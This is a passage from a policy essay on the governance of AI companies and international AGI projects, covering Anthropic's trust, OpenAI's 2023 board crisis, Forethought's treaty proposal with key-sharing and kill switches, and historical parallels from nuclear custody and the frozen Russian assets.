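In 2023 Anthropic said that a large enough supermajority of its stockholders could change the trust or its powers without the trustees' consent. The required majority would rise as the trust gained power over the board. Anthropic's reason was that the trust was an experiment and might need correcting. Trustees who can't be removed are a danger too, particularly if they choose their own successors.

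Critics replied that Anthropic's trust might be powerless. If a few big investors held enough stock to reach the supermajority needed to overrule the trust, the trustees could act only as long as those investors allowed it. Critics worried about Amazon and Google in particular. They also worried that someone could buy enough shares to overrule the trust, install managers who cared only about profit, and sell at a higher price. In 2024 critics obtained Anthropic's charter and learned the thresholds, but they still couldn't tell who could reach them because they didn't know who held how much of each class of stock.

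One suggestion was to give each stockholder votes equal to the square root of their shares, which would give more weight to employees and other small holders. An investor with a million shares would have 1,000 votes. But if the investor divided the shares equally among 100 shell companies, each would have 100 votes, or 10,000 in total. The rule would therefore require a reliable way to identify the ultimate owner of each share.

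loops found that the charter Anthropic adopted in September 2026 gives stockholders no way to overrule the trust. Converting the trust's share into ordinary stock requires the trust's own consent as well as supermajorities of several classes. Any override would therefore have to be in the trust agreement. As of 7 October, neither that agreement nor a separate voting agreement that might restrict whom the trust can appoint had been published. Readers could therefore confirm from the charter that the trust's share was well protected, but they could not tell whether the trust itself could be overruled. loops thought that the public offering might make both documents public, and argued that Anthropic should publish them without waiting for it.

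Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders can overrule Anthropic's trust if the employees agree. Employees vote on certain protections through their Class E stock. Amazon and Google would own 14.6 and 13.4 percent of the company after the offering, almost all of it in non-voting Class N stock. This makes the fear that they would outvote the trustees much weaker.

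Whether this is an improvement depends on the promise. Founders and employees who joined Anthropic because they worried about AI may protect its safety mission better than Amazon would. They would be worse guardians of a promise to share revenue, because they own much of the stock and the money would come at their expense. The company that made the promise could then overrule the custodian if its founders and staff agreed.

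In its filing, Anthropic again defends the ability to change the trust, this time as a way to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". KSL adds that if the trust's share ever passed to someone with no duty to Anthropic's mission, the directors would still have to follow the provisions on public benefit. The case for flexibility is reasonable and resembles the argument for letting key holders repair a faulty enforcer. But someone relying on the trust needs to know exactly who can change it and how many votes they need. The rules changed in September and again in November, and outsiders saw them only after the people bound by them had drafted them.

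### How OpenAI's board lost

On 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, for not being "consistently candid" with it. OpenAI was then a nonprofit that controlled a profit-making company, and investors had no vote on its board. Four of the six directors, the minimum required, supported the dismissal.

Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, offered within three days of Altman's dismissal to hire him and any colleagues who wanted to follow. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to accept unless the board resigned. The signatories included Ilya Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal. Altman was back four days after he was dismissed, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power*), with only one of the four keeping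 a seat.

Nobody had found a flaw in the board's vote to dismiss Altman. A later independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust. It found that the board had been entitled to dismiss him, though his conduct had not required it.

The staff were probably loyal to Altman, but they also had money at stake. They had been about to sell some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and the crisis put the sale in doubt. Microsoft was also an unusually good place for them to go, since it already had the computers and a licence to OpenAI's technology. The board made mistakes that another board might avoid. It gave Microsoft almost no warning, and it never explained its reasons well enough to win over the staff. A board that had published strong evidence on the first day might have survived. Still, once nearly all the staff were ready to leave, it is hard to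 see what the directors could have done with their votes.

### The conditions set by two attorneys general

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a restructuring in which its nonprofit would have given up control of the business. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in their states, had the power to challenge it. In May 2025, after talks with both, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control. Under a revised plan completed that October, the business became a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owned about 26 percent of it and Microsoft about 27 percent.

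The attorneys general agreed not to oppose the plan on several conditions:

- The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them.
- On questions of safety and security, the directors may consider only the company's mission, not the stockholders' profits.
- A safety committee of the Foundation can order the company to hold back a model, even one that passes the company's own risk tests.
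- The committee's chair sits on the Foundation's board but not on the company's, and may attend the company's board meetings as an observer.
- Within a year, the Foundation must have at least two directors, including that chair, who are not also directors of the company.
- Delaware's attorney general receives advance notice of significant changes to the company's governance.

These conditions let a government official go to court on the public's behalf, which Anthropic's trust does not. An attorney general doesn't need to own $2 million of stock to sue. But attorneys general are politicians with many other cases, and a successor may care less about this one.

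The requirement for two separate directors is modest, because two independent directors can ask questions and see papers but can't outvote the rest. At first the two boards had almost the same members, so the people supervising the company were largely supervising themselves. The deadline for appointing the independent directors was in October 2026. OpenAI was still a public benefit corporation in November, when ABC News compared it with Anthropic.

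The safety committee's power to hold back a model may work better in practice than the old board's power to dismiss Altman, because the staff need only refrain from releasing the model, and outsiders would notice if the company released it anyway. They would be much less likely to notice if the company kept using it internally. The rule that directors must ignore profits applies to safety and security, so they could still weigh stockholders' interests when deciding on payments under a promise to share revenue.

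### Making a decision stick

OpenAI's board had enough votes to dismiss Altman but not enough people willing to run the company without him. The same distinction between formal authority and practical control applies to Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream maker, whose independent board was supposed to protect its social mission after Unilever bought the company. Ben & Jerry's accused Unilever of dismissing its chief executive for supporting the brand's political activism. In an article about research by Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School, Fortune (2026) counts only three for-profit companies that have ever had guardians able to override investors: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. Two of the three have already had a serious breakdown, which is discouraging, although three companies are too few to estimate a failure rate.

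Cryptographic keys would not have saved OpenAI's directors. With sole control of the key to the model weights, they might have stopped staff from running the newest models elsewhere and gained some bargaining power. But Microsoft hosted OpenAI's models, and the directors would still have needed engineers.

The custodians of an enforcer need only a working system, a few engineers and a bank that follows instructions, which is less cooperation than getting 770 people to accept a new boss. But the company's staff may have a direct interest in ending the promise. If a company stops paying $90 million a year and investors value the saving at 20 times that amount, its shares become worth $1.8 billion more. Employees who together own a tenth of the stock would gain $180 million. Only a few of them would need to help end the promise, and the rest would have little reason to object.

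A confrontation at Anthropic would probably also go badly for the trustees. They could replace the directors they had chosen, and the new directors could dismiss the chief executive. But the founders would still control three seats and most of the general vote. Many employees might follow the founders, as OpenAI's followed Altman, and Anthropic's employees could also help them overrule the trust. The trustees' best hope would be to act early, with public evidence and a regulator's support.

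### Seats for workers, governments or the public

One remedy is to put different people on the board. In Germany, workers elect half of the supervisory board in companies with more than 2,000 employees, although the shareholders can choose the chair, who breaks ties. In an AI company, worker directors would have the influence over staff that OpenAI's board lacked, and they might well use it to protect a safety rule that their colleagues believed in. But OpenAI's workers got their way in 2023 without any board seats, and if the rule at stake were a promise about revenue, they would have the same financial interest as other stockholders. Worker directors might be most useful to the beneficiaries as a source of information, since the staff would be the first to hear that someone was altering the enforcer.

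A government-appointed director has stronger backing, because the state can fine the company and prosecute employees who disobey the law. That could prevent the company from overriding a refusal. It would also let the government trade the payments for something it wanted more, such as military access to the company's models.

Publicly elected directors would probably care most about the payments but have the least influence over the staff. With three of nine seats, they would be one seat short of a blocking minority. A right to inspect the accounts and sue the company might help them more than a fourth seat, because a court order binds the bank and the employees as well as the other directors.

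A company can also hand over assets in advance, so that keeping its promise depends less on its later cooperation, since taking back assets is harder than skipping a future payment. Anthropic has put 846.8 million shares, about 5 percent of its stock, into a Public Benefit Fund. They were worth about $70 billion at the offer price. Kahn reports that the fund will give to charities and may also support people whom AI has harmed, such as workers who have lost their jobs. But the shares carry no votes, and if the company can choose who runs the fund, it keeps much of the control over who receives the money.

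Trustees could hold some of an enforcer's keys as well as electing directors. With four of the nine keys, they could block a change to the enforcer by refusing to sign, without needing any employee to obey them. They would still depend on employees to keep the payments going. If the founders and staff could legally replace the trustees, they could install new ones who would sign, and gain four keys at once.

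## States as key holders

States are attractive key holders because they are hard to replace or ignore. Anthropic's founders and staff may be able to replace the company's trustees, but they couldn't replace a government such as Japan's. Governments also have courts, police and armies, which a company's engineers would find harder to ignore than a board vote. But a state can also be the one making the promise. A country that leads in AI might promise other countries a share of the gains, and no court could force it to pay if it stopped.

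### Forethought's nine founders

In January 2026, Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* set out a treaty for several states to build AGI together. AGI here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. The treaty is modelled on Intelsat, the international organisation that set up the first global satellite communications network.

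The project would have nine founding states. Five of them (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) already share intelligence as the "Five Eyes". The other four (the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea) are essential to making advanced chips. Members would agree not to train frontier models outside the project without its approval.

The plan is mainly about keeping any one country from controlling AGI, but it also contains a promise to outsiders. Countries that stay out of the race, and so remain "in good standing", would own a tenth of the project:

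| Holder | Share of equity | Can it vote? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| The other eight founders together | 15% | Yes |
| Countries in good standing | 10% | Unclear, if they have not joined |
| Later buyers | 23% | Countries can, companies and individuals can't |

The project would encrypt its model weights and divide them among the founders, and two-thirds of the founders would have to agree before anyone could decrypt them. With nine founders, this is a 6-of-9 rule. Half of the computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding states, and the leaders of every founding state would have access to kill switches. Forethought presents this as work in progress and expects many details to be wrong, but it is one of the few proposals of this size that are specific enough to check.

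### Votes and keys that disagree

Most decisions would need a simple majority, which the United States would hold alone. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes this as "letting the US call the shots day to day", while other countries influence a few major decisions, including those on the AI's basic goals, the release of model weights and amendments to the treaty.

A major decision needs two-thirds of the votes. The United States has 52 percent, so it can block any major decision, but it needs another 14⅔ percentage points from others to pass one.

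The nine founders together have 67 percent, a third of a point more than they need. If the eight smaller founders split their 15 points equally, each has less than 2 points, but if even one refuses, the founders fall short unless other countries make up the difference. Even if countries bought all the remaining equity, the non-founders would together have 33 percent, about a third of a point too little to block the founders when they agree.

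In the plan's summary, a major decision also needs the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, so the United States must persuade five of the other eight. The draft treaty omits this condition, so the United States could get the 14⅔ points it still needs from later buyers and countries in good standing, and overrule all eight other founders.

If companies bought all 23 points on sale, and only voting equity counted, the United States would have 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5 percent, and could amend the treaty alone. The project would sell those points in stages, so the United States might start out in this position, before any were sold. The treaty should therefore state whether unsold and non-voting shares count towards the total, and it should include the founders' two-thirds requirement.

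The keys follow yet another rule. If each founder holds an equal share, six of the eight other founders can decrypt the weights without the United States. The United States could therefore win a vote against releasing the weights, and the others could still decrypt them in breach of the treaty.

Unequal shares could make the keys match the votes. If the United States received four shares and each other founder one, with a threshold of nine, the United States and any five others could meet the threshold, while the other eight together would have only eight shares. But the United States could then also keep the weights locked by refusing to take part, which would prevent the restart of anything that needed them.

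The nine founders are also not independent. If the other Five Eyes countries followed the American lead, the United States would control five keys and need only one more, from Germany, Japan, the Netherlands or South Korea. Those four are just enough to block a decision, so all of them would have to refuse. If each had the invented 0.2 chance of giving way used earlier, at least one would do so 59 percent of the time.

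The smaller founders' best protection may be their role in the chip supply chain rather than the voting rules. Forethought suggests they could threaten to withhold chips or the machines that make them. The Netherlands, with perhaps 2 percent of the votes, has the only company that makes the most advanced of those machines, which gives it leverage until the United States can make its own.

### A switch for each state, a key for six

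The kill switches are meant to stop the United States from seizing the data centres once it has AGI, and any one of the nine governments can use them, even if the other eight object. Using the decryption key requires six of the nine to act together, so any four can block it.

Stopping a dangerous AI system is usually the cautious choice, so it makes sense to let anybody do it. But a state can renege on an agreement by stopping the AI system that enforces it. The table applies the earlier invented probabilities of 0.2 to nine states that can stop the enforcer.

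| States needed to stop the system | Chance that enough are corrupt | Chance that too few will act in an emergency |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87% | 0.00005% |
| 3 | 26% | 0.03% |
| 5 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 6 | 0.31% | 8.6% |

If the promisor is itself one of the nine and has its own switch, the 87 percent becomes 100 percent.

Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, the newsletter version of the plan, acknowledges in a footnote about the switches: "Plausibly, the US wouldn't stand for this." It offers a milder variant in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only its own. If the United States owned half, the others could halve the project's capacity but couldn't shut it down. This variant is a weaker check on a runaway project but works better for an enforcer, because if a state destroyed the copy on its own chips, copies elsewhere could keep paying.

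### Multi-sovereign deterrence

Some strategists expect rival states to threaten to sabotage one another's AI projects to deter any state from seeking dominance through AI. Multi-sovereign AI deterrence, a proposal that builds on this idea, would have an international body gather most of the world's advanced computing power in a few monitored sites, develop AI there and let states use it for approved purposes. The body could punish violations by restricting a state's access, and harsher penalties would require broader agreement.

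States would also keep ways to act without the body. Perhaps 30 percent of them, acting together, could trigger remote off-switches in the data centres, although the threshold might be higher, possibly above half. In an extreme case, a single state could bomb a data centre, so the sites would be far from cities.

Relying on a single custodian is risky because anyone who captured it would control most of the world's computing power. If the custodian needed broad agreement to act, a group of states could also protect a dangerous project by declining to intervene. Cutting off a state's access achieves little if it has already seized the chips on its territory, whereas a switch inside the chips might still work. The 30 percent threshold is a compromise. It should be low enough that a coalition can't shield a project, and high enough that one or two states can't shut down everyone's AI out of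 spite.

These are good reasons for letting several states stop a dangerous system, but they don't apply to a system that is supposed to keep paying. With nine members, 30 percent means three states, and the chance of three corrupt ones is 26 percent according to the table. Missiles can destroy an enforcer but can't make it pay, and most beneficiaries live in countries that could never credibly threaten to use them.

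The off-switch would be more useful to beneficiaries if it controlled the promisor's commercial data centres instead of the enforcer. Three states could then threaten to shut down the data centres if the payments stopped. They could also make that threat in unrelated disputes, such as over fishing rights, so a leading AI power would need a strong reason to agree to the arrangement.

### The Baruch Plan and the veto

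States have tried to put a dangerous technology under joint control before. In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the United Nations for an international authority that would own or manage all potentially dangerous atomic activity, from uranium mines to reactors. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working. Baruch insisted that no country be able to veto the punishment of a violator, although the five permanent members of the Security Council could veto almost any other substantive decision.

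The Soviet Union expected to be in the minority on any such vote and refused to give up its veto. It also wanted the United States to destroy its bombs first and discuss controls afterwards. At the end of December, the UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Security Council never adopted it.

The veto was only part of the problem, because Stalin's scientists were already working on a bomb, which they tested in 1949, and neither side wanted to disarm first. Dean Acheson, who had led work on an earlier version of the plan, thought Baruch's fight over the veto was pointless, because punishing a great power would mean war however the Council voted. Forethought's plan avoids this fight by leaving the strongest state with a veto over every major decision. That probably makes American consent more likely, but the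 project could then never formally punish the United States.

The earlier version had a better idea for beneficiaries to borrow, which was to spread the authority's plants among many countries. If a state seized the plants on its soil, everyone else would have warning, and the other countries would still have plants of their own.

### Two keys for a missile

Britain and the United States shared custody of nuclear missiles from 1959 to 1963. The Royal Air Force operated 60 American-built Thor missiles at bases in eastern England. A British officer's key started the launch and an American officer's key armed the warhead, which remained in American custody. This was a 2-of-2 rule in which the two keys did different jobs.

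With the probabilities used above, this is worse than a 6-of-9 rule in both respects. Both holders would be corrupt 4 percent of the time, and at least one would be missing or unwilling 36 percent of the time. But a missile that isn't launched does no harm, so the designers could accept frequent refusals. The same rule would suit a large and irreversible change to an enforcer. It would be a bad rule for keeping one running, because either government could end the payments by withholding its key.

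A key also protects a weapon only if the other side's soldiers can't take the key. In 1960, American legislators touring NATO bases in Europe found allied aircraft carrying American nuclear weapons guarded by a single young American sentry. The visit helped persuade President Kennedy to order coded locks for such weapons in 1962. With the locks in place, an ally that overpowered the guard would still have needed the code. Encrypting model weights offers similar protection, at least while nobody is running the model.

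When the Soviet Union broke up, about 1,900 strategic warheads remained in Ukraine, but Moscow had the codes needed to unlock them. Some experts thought Ukrainian engineers could have bypassed the codes in a year or two. Ukraine instead gave up the warheads in return for a 1994 promise by Russia, Britain and the United States to respect its borders. Russia broke that promise 20 years later, when Ukraine no longer had nuclear weapons to deter it.

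### A uranium bank with fixed rules

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, has tried to keep politics out of a promise to supply reactor fuel by fixing the conditions in advance. Since 2019 it has owned a reserve of low-enriched uranium at a metal plant in Kazakhstan. The reserve holds up to 90 tonnes, about enough for the core of one large power reactor. Its purpose is to spare countries that buy fuel abroad from building their own enrichment plants for fear that suppliers will cut them off.

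A country can buy from the bank, at the market price, if it meets three main conditions:

1. Its supply has been disrupted and it can't get fuel on the market or from another government.
2. The IAEA has found no diversion of its declared nuclear material, and the agency's board isn't considering any problem with its inspections.
3. It has a comprehensive inspection agreement with the IAEA in force.

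The agency's director general decides whether the country qualifies, so the country's rivals on the board don't vote on the sale. They could still put the second condition in doubt by raising a problem with the country's inspections. Because Kazakhstan is landlocked, the IAEA had to arrange transit with Russia and China, either of which could make a delivery difficult. No country asked for fuel in the bank's first years, so nobody knows how the bank would work in a serious dispute.

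Forethought's draft treaty also sets conditions for good standing. A non-member qualifies if it hasn't trained models above a certain size without permission and hasn't attacked a member. But the voting members decide whether a country meets these conditions, as one of the "major decisions", and the draft doesn't specify what happens when they can't agree. The United States can block a two-thirds vote, so it can keep any country from gaining good standing if recognition requires such a vote, or from losing it if removal does.

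The countries in good standing also have a reason to want fewer countries to qualify, because they share a fixed tenth of the equity, half of it divided equally and half by population. If 180 countries qualified, each would get about 0.028 percent of the equity from the equal half. If 90 of them lost their standing, that amount would double for the rest. It would be safer to have an outside official judge each country's standing by published conditions, as at the uranium bank, particularly if payments continued until that official found a violation.

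### Russia's money in Brussels

The largest recent test of shared custody between states is the EU's freeze of about €210 billion belonging to the Russian central bank, which followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Most of the money is at Euroclear, a securities depository in Brussels. Russia still owns the assets, but the states that host them decide whether they can move. Balliauw (2026), in *The Euroclear Saga*, finds it a mystery that Russia didn't bring most of the money home before the invasion.

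The EU's freeze on Russian assets originally lasted six months at a time, and all 27 members had to agree to each renewal. One refusal would have released the money. The Moscow Times (2025) identified Hungary and Slovakia as the most likely to refuse.

On 12 December 2025 the EU replaced these renewals with the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2025/2600* (2025). The regulation bans transfers of the assets until Russia has ended the war and paid Ukraine enough to rebuild, and its actions no longer seriously threaten the EU's economy. The European Commission must review the ban every year, starting by the end of 2026, but the ban doesn't lapse if member states disagree.

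The EU used Article 122(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which covers economic emergencies. Sanctions law requires unanimity, but Article 122 needs only a qualified majority, normally 15 of the 27 states with 65 percent of the population. The number of governments needed to end the freeze therefore rose from 1 to 15. Every member formally lost its veto over renewal, though the worry had been about Hungary and Slovakia. The regulation cites sabotage, energy prices and the cost of the war, and doesn't mention the veto. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) explains that the EU acted because a member might have vetoed a renewal and forced the return of the assets.

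An enforcer's designers should copy the result, since the freeze now continues unless many governments agree to end it. But the method should worry them, because a majority used another article in the treaty to remove a minority's veto without its consent. Verfassungsblog's *From Security to Economics* (2025) argues that the measure is still foreign policy and that the EU had no power to adopt it this way. The Russian central bank has challenged it in the EU's courts, according to Global Sanctions' *Russian Central Bank begins EU Court challenge to regulation freezing its assets* (2026). A successful challenge could restore the vetoes.

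### Why Belgium could say no

Keeping the money from Russia proved easier than giving it to Ukraine. In the autumn of 2025 the Commission and Germany wanted to use the frozen assets to fund a large interest-free loan, which Ukraine would repay only if Russia paid reparations. Belgium objected because it feared that it would have to pay if a court later ordered the return of the money, a claim that could run to hundreds of billions of euros.

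Balliauw describes how the plan collapsed at a summit on 18 December. Denmark's prime minister had warned that the others might outvote Belgium, but Belgium's prime minister, Bart De Wever, had phoned around and knew that enough members had doubts to form a blocking minority. Belgium then asked the other members for an unlimited guarantee. To the Belgians' surprise, the Commission accepted most of their demands. But Italy's prime minister could never have got an unlimited guarantee through parliament, and France, whose banks held about €18 billion of Russian assets, also sided with the opponents. The leaders agreed to borrow €90 billion for Ukraine instead.

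But adding the loan to the EU's budget still required every member's consent, and Hungary withheld its consent until 23 April 2026, after its prime minister, Viktor Orbán, had lost an election.

The Moscow Times' *Euroclear Sues Russian Central Bank in Belgian Court* (2026) reports that a Moscow court ordered Euroclear to pay more than $250 billion in damages, and that Euroclear sued in Belgium to block the ruling. The December regulation already forbids anyone to enforce such rulings in the EU. Each side's courts are strong on their own territory, and the money is in Brussels. In November, the Russian central bank's lawyers complained to a Brussels court about "miraculous changes" to a European regulation over the summer, which they said answered legal points they had raised. The Brussels Times' *Russian Central Bank takes Euroclear to court seeking documents* (2026) reports their allegation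 that Euroclear and EU officials had worked on the changes together. Whether or not that is true, a custodian has an advantage over the owner of the assets when the custodian's host writes the law.

One proposal is to move the Russian assets to a new custodian that belongs to the EU as a whole. Liboreiro (2026), in *Could an EU custodian break the long deadlock on the Russian assets?*, explains that this custodian would have no home country for Moscow to single out, and that Belgium would get an indemnity for the move. Supporters point out that the United States moved $1.7 billion of Iraqi state assets to an account at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York in 2003. Belgian officials admit that the idea answers some of their objections. The European Central Bank and others still worry that foreign governments would see any use of the money as confiscation and move their own reserves elsewhere.

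By late November 2026, Ukraine still had no access to the principal of Russia's frozen assets. Shandra (2026), in *EU ambassador says Russia's frozen assets will stay off the table*, reports the EU ambassador in Kyiv as saying that adding the assets to talks on the next long-term budget would make them impossible. A week later, a 14-hour summit ended without agreement on a further €45 billion loan. Eyal (2026), in *Fractured EU leaves Ukraine hanging as $64b loan talks stall*, blames disputes over who should pay and vetoes from Slovakia, Hungary and the Czech Republic.

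### The state that has the building

The state where an enforcer's data centre is located can cut the power, arrest the staff or pass a law forbidding them to follow the key holders' orders, even if lawyers have designed a custodian with no home country. Belgium could hold up a plan that most of the EU's leading governments wanted with control of only the accounts, whereas a state that hosts an enforcer also has the machines.

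In Forethought's plan, half of those machines are in the United States. The United States would need five other founders to unlock the stored weights, but once the project was running a model, the decrypted weights would be inside American buildings, protected from the American government only by the chips themselves. Contractors in the United States would also know how to train a replacement. The other founders could switch everything off if the United States had agreed to the switches and they still worked.

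Keeping copies of the enforcer in several countries would help, as distributing Acheson's atomic plants in the same way would have. This protects the enforcer better than it protects the secrecy of its weights, since each additional site is another place from which somebody could steal them.

A host can also leave the agreement. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a member withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. At the end of 2002, North Korea removed the IAEA's seals and cameras from its reactor site and expelled the inspectors. It announced its withdrawal in January 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The reactor and the fuel were in North Korea the whole time, and the treaty provided no way to remove them.

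Forethought's draft has no withdrawal clause, so under the usual rules of treaty law, a state can leave only if the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it, and must give a year's notice. Few governments would let these rules stop them from leaving over something as important as AGI. The draft should at least settle what happens to a departing state's key share, switch and data centres, because otherwise four founders could permanently lock the weights by leaving with their shares.

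The treaty would also be temporary. Its members would have to negotiate permanent arrangements within five years of achieving AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. Forethought sensibly wants to avoid locking in major decisions. But renegotiating then would be bad for anyone relying on the promised tenth, because the United States would already have AGI and would need its partners' chips, money and engineers much less than when it signed.

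### Would governments hold out for the beneficiaries?

The nine founding states have about 760 million people, less than a tenth of the world's population. Nearly everyone the promise to outsiders is meant to help lives outside those states. Forethought acknowledges that the arrangement is unrepresentative and unjust, but defends it as perhaps the only feasible one.

The founders would also gain from cutting the outsiders' share. If they abolished it and divided the 10 points proportionally among the other holders, the American stake would rise from 52 to nearly 58 percent. As long as the founders stayed united, an order to do this would need votes only from people who gained from it. Giving some keys to states outside the founding group, with a veto over any reduction in their share, would correct the imbalance.

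Even a government that does represent the beneficiaries might sell its signature. Suppose a country's people are due $10 billion a year, and its government values each dollar they receive as much as 30 cents of its own. The promisor can then win the government's signature by offering anything it values at slightly more than $3 billion, such as weapons, chips or a trade deal. A company that offered this to an individual key holder would be committing a crime, but between governments it is ordinary diplomacy, and no deposit or signature-tracing scheme would deter it.

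Something similar happened to Koreans whom Japan had forced to work during its colonial rule. In 1965 South Korea accepted $300 million in grants and $200 million in loans from Japan, and the two governments declared all claims settled "completely and finally". South Korea spent most of the money on industry and infrastructure, including a steelworks, and passed only a small part to victims' families. The spending probably helped the economy a great deal, but the people with the claims hadn't agreed to the exchange, and their lawsuits were still straining relations between the two countries more than 50 years later.

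Governments also change, and whoever is in power controls the state's key. Over 30 years, most of the nine founders would have had half a dozen governments or more. Some would care about the promise, and others would have campaigned against it. Hungary's veto ended when Orbán was defeated, but an election in another country could just as easily bring in a government that blocks decisions.

The enforcer could make betrayal politically riskier for governments by paying their people directly instead of paying the governments. A finance minister who traded away a payment that every voter received each quarter would have to explain why it had stopped, whereas trading away a line in the national budget might draw only a few critical articles. This protection would be strongest in democracies where people were already used to the money, and close to useless where governments don't hold real elections.
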